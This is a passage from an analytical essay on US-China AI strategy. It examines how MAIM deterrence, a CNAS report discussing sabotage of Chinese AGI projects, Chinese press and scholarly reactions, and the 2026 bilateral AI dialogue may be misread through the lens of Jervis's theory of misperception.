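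The description also makes the assurance harder to believe. Hendrycks and Khoja write that under MAIM states disrupt a project "whenever a rival perceives them as imminent threats". On this account, the threatener's belief about the project triggers the attack. Chinese officials can control their laboratories but not American intelligence estimates. If Jervis is right, they will also overestimate how harmless their work looks to the Americans, just as the Americans will overestimate how defensive their threat looks to China. China might then continue work it thinks is obviously permitted, and the United States might attack in the belief that it had given clear warning.

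Rehman and his colleagues call the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this mistakes self-defence for aggression, because the state seeking total dominance is the one acting unilaterally. But a threat can be defensive in purpose and coercive in effect, as the British navy was for Japan. Their reply, like Crowe's insistence that British policy was a duty, justifies the conduct without changing its effect on the other side.

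Parts of MAIM are coercive even in Schelling's narrower sense. Warning a rival not to begin a recursion is deterrence, but Hendrycks also suggests that states use their ability to sabotage a project as leverage to demand transparency, which is compellence. Chinese officials would want to know whether admitting inspectors to one data centre would lead to demands to see others. They might also fear that inspectors would learn where an attack would do the most damage.

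### When the rival protects its laboratories

Hendrycks and Khoja also consider a rival that hardens its laboratories against attack and brushes off demands for transparency and negotiation, even after some intermediate sabotage. They write that other states would then have "ample confirmation of the rival's belligerent intentions" and could consider "sober next steps".

This is very close to the reasoning Jervis warned about. A government whose laboratories had just been sabotaged would have an obvious reason to protect them, whatever it was building there. Protecting them would be "ample confirmation" only if a peaceful state would almost never do the same. Hendrycks and Khoja don't discuss what a frightened but peaceful state would do.

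The proposals describe a rival that refuses talks as well as strengthening its defences. The refusal is more informative than the defences alone, because a peaceful government has less reason to refuse talks. If China strengthened its defences while offering to negotiate, the proposals' argument would leave room for a milder interpretation. A government may still find it hard to negotiate with a state that is attacking it, particularly if its public would see the talks as surrender.

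Laboratories also have good reasons unrelated to MAIM to improve their security. Hendrycks and his co-authors urge states to keep terrorists from stealing model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI system, and to guard against disloyal insiders. Insiders and stolen access are also among a saboteur's best tools. A Chinese laboratory that followed this advice would therefore become harder to sabotage, and American analysts might think it was preparing a dash for superintelligence.

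### If China made the threat

A simple way to test whether a threat looks defensive is to swap the countries. Suppose a former head of a leading Chinese internet company, a technology entrepreneur and an adviser to one of China's AI laboratories published a strategy in Beijing. They observe that American companies openly plan to automate AI research, and that no state could be safe if one of them succeeded. They conclude that China should prepare to corrupt those companies' training runs, then to disable their cooling and power supplies and, as a last resort, to hit their data centres with missiles. They ask the Americans to admit Chinese inspectors and to build data centres far from Washington's suburbs, so that fewer people would die. They also hope to keep China at the forefront of AI, and they describe the whole plan as stabilizing.

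Washington would almost certainly not read this as defensive. American officials took China's access to ports and water utilities as preparation for attack, and the Chinese remarks in Geneva about Taiwan did not persuade them otherwise. In their case for vague deterrents, Hendrycks and Khoja cite the possibility that American generals might answer a destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear weapons. If they might, a Chinese attack on a power plant serving a data centre would be extremely dangerous, even if Beijing regarded it as a restrained middle step. A reader of Hendrycks's post who described himself as very much inside the Washington policy world wrote that national security officials have already called military force an acceptable response to some cyberattacks.

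*Superintelligence Strategy*, the paper that proposes MAIM, anticipates how China would see American actions better than Washington probably would. Hendrycks told American readers that rivals "will not sit idly by" if the United States tries to build superintelligence, whether or not it could control the system. In one of the paper's scenarios, an American project pulls ahead of China's without reaching superintelligence, and Beijing still condemns it as a serious escalation. The paper treats such a reaction as foreseeable and as a reason for American restraint. Crowe never considered as carefully how British policy looked from Berlin. But the paper applies this insight to an American project to build superintelligence, and hardly at all to an American threat to destroy another country's project.

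American officials would say that the two cases differ because American laboratories are private companies that sell products, and because an elected government under a free press would not use AI to subjugate anyone. Chinese officials could answer that their companies sell products too, and that China has promised to attack only after being attacked. Each side's reasons are most convincing to that side, because they rest on its knowledge of its own country. Some of the reasons may still be true, but comparing them doesn't establish which.

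A threat may still work even if the rival sees it as hostile. Neither Washington nor Moscow thought the other's missiles were friendly, and both were careful. An American government faced with the hypothetical Chinese strategy might denounce it in public while privately telling its companies to slow down. Americans also cannot assume that Chinese officials would react as Americans would, since the two publics responded differently in the paired surveys.

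An American official who read the imaginary Chinese strategy would probably want to know what China was doing to restrain its own laboratories. If the strategy's proponents had no answer and were also urging Chinese companies to pull ahead, the official would conclude that the plan was a way to win the race. A Chinese official can ask the same question of the Americans who propose MAIM, and they have no good answer until their government limits its own companies.

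## How Chinese sources have read American talk of sabotage

In August 2026 the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, published a report on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that performs about as well as people on a wide variety of tasks. Part of the report, by former White House official Jacob Stokes, considers how the United States might sabotage or bomb a Chinese project to build AGI. The Chinese press began attacking the report within about a week.

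### What the CNAS report proposed

In CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), Stokes gives American policymakers nine recommendations. One is to run a scenario exercise that tests when and how the United States might intervene to stop China from developing AGI. He also wants the government to prepare to steal or reverse-engineer the technology if China gets it first, and to open diplomatic channels with China to discuss AGI.

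Stokes writes that a state that has fallen behind could "try to sabotage the leading state's AGI systems" by physical infiltration or cyberattack, and that cyberattacks "might not provoke large-scale retaliation", as quoted in Wilkins (2026), *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*. He thinks so because states already partly accept cyberattacks as normal practice short of war, according to Dir.bg's *Съветник на Обама*, a Bulgarian news report. He considers missiles and bombs the most dangerous option and the most likely to escalate, according to TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI*.

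Stokes also argues in the report that AGI would not automatically make either country dominant, because a government would still have to turn it into wealth or military power and might fail to do so. He warns that the race could raise the risk of war or disaster. These doubts weaken the case for bombing, since a state that isn't sure AGI would bring dominance has less reason to risk a war over it.

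MAIM's proponents present their threat as a deterrent, with a threshold that a rival can avoid crossing. Stokes mostly discusses plans that Washington would make for itself, and a rival can't comply with a plan it hasn't been told about. His threshold is also lower, because human-level AI falls well short of superintelligence. He describes AGI as the "North Star" of Silicon Valley's AI community, so he is considering how to stop China from reaching something that American companies are openly trying to build.

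The Bulgarian report criticizes Stokes for ignoring China's likely response to a bombing. That seems too harsh, since he compared the options by their risk of retaliation and escalation. But estimating how hard a rival will retaliate doesn't show what it will conclude about one's aims. Stokes recommends both talks about AGI and an exercise in stopping China from getting it, but doesn't advise on how to explain the exercise to the people invited to the talks.

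At an online event on 3 September, Stokes also said that the Pentagon and the NSA should start working out what intelligence they would need to justify such action, according to *“鲁莽至极”，美智库竟提议袭击中国数据中心* (2026), an article on the Shanghai nationalist news site Guancha. If American diplomats then asked a Chinese official about his country's laboratories, he would have reason to wonder why they were asking.

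### The reaction in the Chinese press

Global Times, a newspaper owned by the Communist Party's *People's Daily*, replied in English. Its commentator called talk of attacking civilian infrastructure "indistinguishable from terrorism" and stressed that CNAS is close to official Washington. Kurt Campbell, later the White House coordinator for Indo-Pacific affairs, helped found CNAS in 2007, and it has long advised the US government. The commentator thought some of Stokes's ideas could later enter policy through the "revolving door".

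This resembles Jervis's ninth hypothesis, that people see a rival as more centralised than it is. The inference has some basis, though, because people move between American think tanks and government and take their ideas with them. Chinese readers may also be generalising from Chinese think tanks. Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS), for example, does research that Chinese ministries commission.

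The Global Times commentator attributed the report to a "tech-hegemony mindset" and "Cold War fantasy", and never considered that Stokes might be afraid of China. According to TechRadar, Stokes warned that China could use AGI to make cyber weapons. The commentary fits Jervis's view that the other side's fear is the motive people most often miss.

Another misreading concerns Stokes's remark that policymakers should "work backwards from the science to the policy implications". The Global Times took this as an admission that "policy impact" had been the point from the start. But Guancha reported that Stokes was comparing the task to the way earlier policymakers had learned about nuclear weapons. He meant that officials should understand the technology before deciding what to do about it. Guancha translated "implications" as *yingxiang*, which usually means influence or effect. The Global Times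 commentator may have worked from a similar translation, or may just have found the phrase useful.

The commentator also wrote of a "preemptive strike", while Guancha's Chinese term means a preventive strike. Bombing a data centre because of an AI system that doesn't exist yet would be preventive. Preemption is easier to justify, so the Global Times wording makes the idea sound slightly better than it is.

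Guancha, writing for readers in China, was more careful in one respect. It claimed in its headline that an American think tank was proposing to attack Chinese data centres, but conceded in the article that a think-tank report is not a US government decision. It still objected that such open discussion poisons the atmosphere. It also quoted William Hartung, an American arms analyst, who thought that attacking data centres to prevent China from using them in certain ways in future would be extremely reckless.

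Western headlines were no more accurate. According to TechRadar's headline, Stokes told the United States to bomb Chinese data centres, but he had recommended an exercise and listed bombing as the most dangerous option. The exaggeration in the Chinese headline is therefore weak evidence that Chinese sources read Americans in a distinctive way. TechRadar's writer also asked whether, by the same reasoning, China would be justified in bombing American data centres.

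Both Chinese articles left out the parts of the report most likely to calm their readers, including the proposed talks and Stokes's doubts that AGI would bring dominance. Guancha took its account of the report from a Hong Kong newspaper, so its writer may never have seen those parts. The Global Times commentator did mention Stokes's warning about escalation. But someone writing in English for foreigners has an interest in making proposals for sabotage embarrassing to voice in Washington, and sounding outraged is a good way to do that. A frightened writer would have produced much the same article, so it is weak evidence of how worried anyone in the Chinese government is.

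### Where Chinese specialists accept the reasoning

Chinese specialists discuss the same dangers more calmly. In June 2026 CISS (2026) circulated a Chinese summary of a paper that Philip Root, a former official at the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, wrote for the American research institute RAND. Root compared the race for AGI to the nuclear arms race and modelled it as a game in several stages. He found that the two countries would gain most by cooperating, but that MAIM dominates the outcome because each has an incentive to damage the other's hardware or software. The CISS editors neither endorsed nor objected to this reasoning.

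Root thinks the two countries might stop racing and sabotaging each other if each recognised that misuse of AGI, loss of control over it and its spread to others could destroy them both. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each country can either cooperate or race and sabotage the other. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both sabotage. If only one sabotages, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each does better by sabotaging, whatever the other does, so both end up with 1.

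Now suppose both come to believe that racing and sabotage carry a shared danger that costs each country 2 whenever either of them does it. Sabotaging a cooperative rival now yields only 2, which is worse than the 3 from cooperating. But a country that cooperates while its rival sabotages gets −2, and if both sabotage, each gets −1. If a country thinks its rival will cooperate with probability q, cooperating is worth

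3q − 2(1 − q) = 5q − 2,

and sabotage is worth

2q − (1 − q) = 3q − 1.

The shared danger makes cooperation possible, but cooperating is better for each side only if it thinks the other is more likely than not to cooperate (q above one half). A government that takes its own goodwill for granted may do too little to persuade its rival that it will probably cooperate.

Other Chinese scholars accept more of the deterrence argument themselves. *中美人工智能发展、应用与治理* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), published by CISS, collects five essays on AI in China and the United States. In one, Qi Haotian of Peking University writes that AI could make it easier for the stronger side to find and strike its rival's nuclear forces. The stronger side would then be tempted to attack, and the weaker side might feel that it had to use its weapons or lose them. MAIM's proponents start from nearly the same fear.

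Qi also refuses to call the competition in military AI a security dilemma. He thinks it is more dangerous than that, because neither country is satisfied with the status quo and both hope the technology will shift the balance in their favour. Jervis likewise refused to call the hostility between Japan and the United States in the 1930s a spiral. If Qi is right, Americans and Chinese are partly correct about each other, and clearer communication would correct only their mistakes. His claim is more believable than the usual assurances because a Chinese scholar has little to gain by saying this about his own country.

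These essays come from people who favour dialogue. CISS has held fourteen rounds of unofficial talks about AI with the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, since October 2019. Chinese officers who plan for war have no reason to publish what they think about sabotaging American laboratories or being sabotaged, so neither the scholars' calm nor the Global Times's anger is reliable evidence of those officers' views.

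### Whether China thinks it is racing

A government making a dash for AGI should hear a threat to stop it differently from a government that isn't. CNAS finds that AGI is moving up Beijing's list of priorities but does not guide the Chinese AI community as it does Silicon Valley, "at least not yet", and may never do so. Lu Chuanying, of Tongji University, gives a compatible account in the CISS essays, writing that China's strategy documents do not explicitly put forward the concept of AGI. He contrasts an American path, which concentrates resources on a few companies' most advanced models, with a Chinese one that spreads AI through industry and public services and builds general ability along the way.

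Lu still describes both as paths to AGI. In Beijing, "we are not racing for AGI" and "we will get there by a steadier route" may seem to mean nearly the same thing, but an American planner worried about China getting AGI at all would see a large difference. According to Guancha, Stokes also thinks a surprise Chinese breakthrough might come from robotics and other AI that acts in the physical world, the same practical uses that Lu contrasts with the American race.

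Chinese officials who believe Lu's account would be more likely to suspect that AGI is a pretext for holding back Chinese AI of every kind than to conclude that the American threat has nothing to do with them. The target, sure that its own conduct is harmless, then makes the same mistake that Jervis described in threateners.

American export controls on chips make this suspicion easier to hold. Lu treats them as part of a plan to preserve a generation's lead in technology. Xiao Qian, the deputy director of CISS, writes that Washington has made export controls, investment limits and technology alliances part of a story about winning the AI race. Cai and Wang (2026), in *从技术到权力* ("From Technology to Power"), cite research that found American AI strategy becoming more confrontational and less concerned with governance in Donald Trump's second term. The Global Times called the CNAS report the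 next stage of "technology containment".

Americans can give other reasons for the controls, such as keeping advanced chips out of the Chinese military. But they do not always discuss the controls separately from strikes. CNAS (2026) featured Stokes's report in its 2 September digest on how, or whether, to restrict China's access to advanced chips. A Chinese reader could easily see the controls and the talk of strikes as milder and harsher forms of one policy.

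### How China's assurances look to Americans

Chinese writers also assume that their country's goodwill is easy to see. Xiao writes that China has repeatedly shown its openness to talks on AI safety and has published policy documents on the subject, but that outsiders often overlook this. Jervis expected most governments not to notice when others miss their good intentions, but Xiao does notice. Her remedy is for Washington to change how it thinks about China, and she does not consider what China might do differently to be believed.

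Guancha ended its article by restating that China wants AI to serve people and military AI to stay under human control, and that it opposes turning technology into a weapon. Qi, writing in the same volume as Xiao, gives a skeptical American official enough reason to doubt that assurance. He writes that China's leader has repeatedly called for the armed forces to adopt AI faster, and he sees the contest for military advantage in AI as a typical zero-sum game that neither side will give up. He says that although China keeps promising not to enter an AI arms race, in practice each side still treats the other's new deployments as pressure to do more.

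China's older assurances have the same weakness. Since its first nuclear test in 1964, it has promised never to use nuclear weapons first, and its leaders often say that China will never seek hegemony. A state with aggressive plans could easily make both promises, so Americans pay more attention to what China builds. Introducing another of Stokes's papers, CNAS observes that China's rapid nuclear build-up is raising questions about how the country makes nuclear decisions. Chinese leaders may see the build-up as a way to make sure that their forces would survive an American first strike, which would be consistent with the promise not to strike first. But Americans would have to believe that promise already to read the build-up that way.

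Even the Global Times did not rely on China's pledge never to use nuclear weapons first. Its commentator reminded readers that China and the United States are nuclear powers and that the meaning of a strike on Chinese data centres "needs no elaboration". Stokes had discussed conventional missiles and bombs. Under the pledge, China should not answer such an attack with nuclear weapons, however terrible the war that followed, but the commentator evidently wanted American readers to worry that it might. The warning is fair, since any war between nuclear powers could get out of hand, but it works only on people who do not wholly trust the pledge.

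The same commentary warned that the global digital order would collapse if governments could label other countries' power grids and communications hubs strategic threats. To an American reader, the obvious reply was Volt Typhoon. The commentary did not mention it, and a state-run newspaper could hardly have done so after the official denials.

Americans also accuse China of using milder means to hold back American AI. In June 2026 OpenAI reported that operators working for Beijing had run covert social media campaigns to influence the American debate about AI and data centres. *China-Linked Technology Companies Target U.S. AI Companies and Data Centers* (2026), a brief from the hawkish Foundation for Defense of Democracies, treated the campaigns as an example of a nation using deception to stop its rivals from building AI. Senator Tom Cotton asked the Justice Department to investigate.

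*Americans' Opposition to Data Centers Has Nothing to Do with China* (Gong and Hu, 2026), a reply in the Chinese state newspaper *Science and Technology Daily*, said that none of the accusers had provided any evidence. Gong and Hu may be right about most of the opposition, since Americans surely need no encouragement from abroad to dislike having a data centre next door. But the accounts OpenAI described could still have existed. Each side treated the other's interest in its data centres as hostile and its own behaviour as beyond suspicion, and in the paired surveys this thinking was especially strong among Chinese respondents.

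### The talks of 2026

While these articles were appearing, the two governments were arranging to talk. Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 and agreed to open a dialogue between their governments. They announced more detail when Xi visited Washington in September. The news report *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' versions. The White House wrote that the two countries had established the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", and the Chinese State Council called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", but the texts otherwise nearly match. Both promise an exchange of views on risks and benefits and a channel for reporting incidents.

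Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence" and has his officials say "super intelligence" for AI of every kind. This could make it harder to threaten only the most dangerous projects. MAIM's proponents use "superintelligence" for systems that far exceed human ability, and their assurance to China depends on distinguishing those systems from ordinary AI. If an American official warned China against building superintelligence, a Chinese listener who knew how the administration uses the word might reasonably ask whether the warning also covered chatbots.

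The incident channel would address a danger that CISS writers describe. Xiao writes that governments are increasingly likely to mistake an AI failure for a hostile act, because they cannot easily tell a technical fault from an attack. Qi suggests that such a channel should only establish whether a reported anomaly is real and how far it has spread, and leave the question of blame for later. Each side would quickly send the other a short standard message giving the time of the event, the sectors affected, its first guess about the cause and how confident it is, any signs of disguise, and what it had done to contain the problem.

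Dong Ting, another CISS researcher, notes that during the Cuban missile crisis the Americans took almost twelve hours to decode an important letter from the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev. The hotline that the two governments set up in 1963 resolved none of their disagreements, but she credits it with giving leaders some hours in which they did not have to react. A similar channel could give a Chinese laboratory time to look for an ordinary fault after a failed training run. It would help less if the Americans really had sabotaged the run, since they would have a strong reason to deny it. If Washington had publicly threatened sabotage, even an honest denial would be hard to believe.

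Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said in a speech in New York on 10 November that the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems" and that the two sides expected to compare ways of testing advanced models before release, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). An official sure that his country's intentions are plain would not need such a dialogue, so the speech is some evidence against Jervis's claim. Bessent also said the two countries would go on competing for supremacy in AI.

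Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Three days earlier, the US Commerce Department had tightened its limits on advanced chips, including those in data centres abroad where Chinese companies can rent computing power. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* describes a friendly meeting of about an hour. Trump told Xi that "we are never going to have a problem" while they were both in charge. This assurance does not cover their successors, a limit that Jervis pointed out.

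The next day Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that AI should not start major military operations without human involvement, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. In the same interview he called Chinese AI models "dangerous" and said that keeping the American lead was the best defence against them. American officials probably see no contradiction between the agreement and keeping the lead. Chinese officials who heard the whole interview had as much reason to remember these remarks as the agreement.

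The agreement may also be less definite than Bessent made it sound. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that it did not appear in any written statement after the talks. Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, reported only that Xi had told Trump the two countries should work together to "ensure that AI remains under human control", as quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Xi was making a proposal about AI in general, whereas Bessent described a commitment by both men about military operations. The American account of the 2024 Geneva meeting had likewise turned indirect Chinese remarks into something close to an admission.

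Even on Bessent's version, the agreement would not protect either country's AI projects from the other. It covers decisions that AI might make without people. If an American or Chinese officer ordered a cyberattack on the other country's training run, a human would have made the decision, as the agreement requires.
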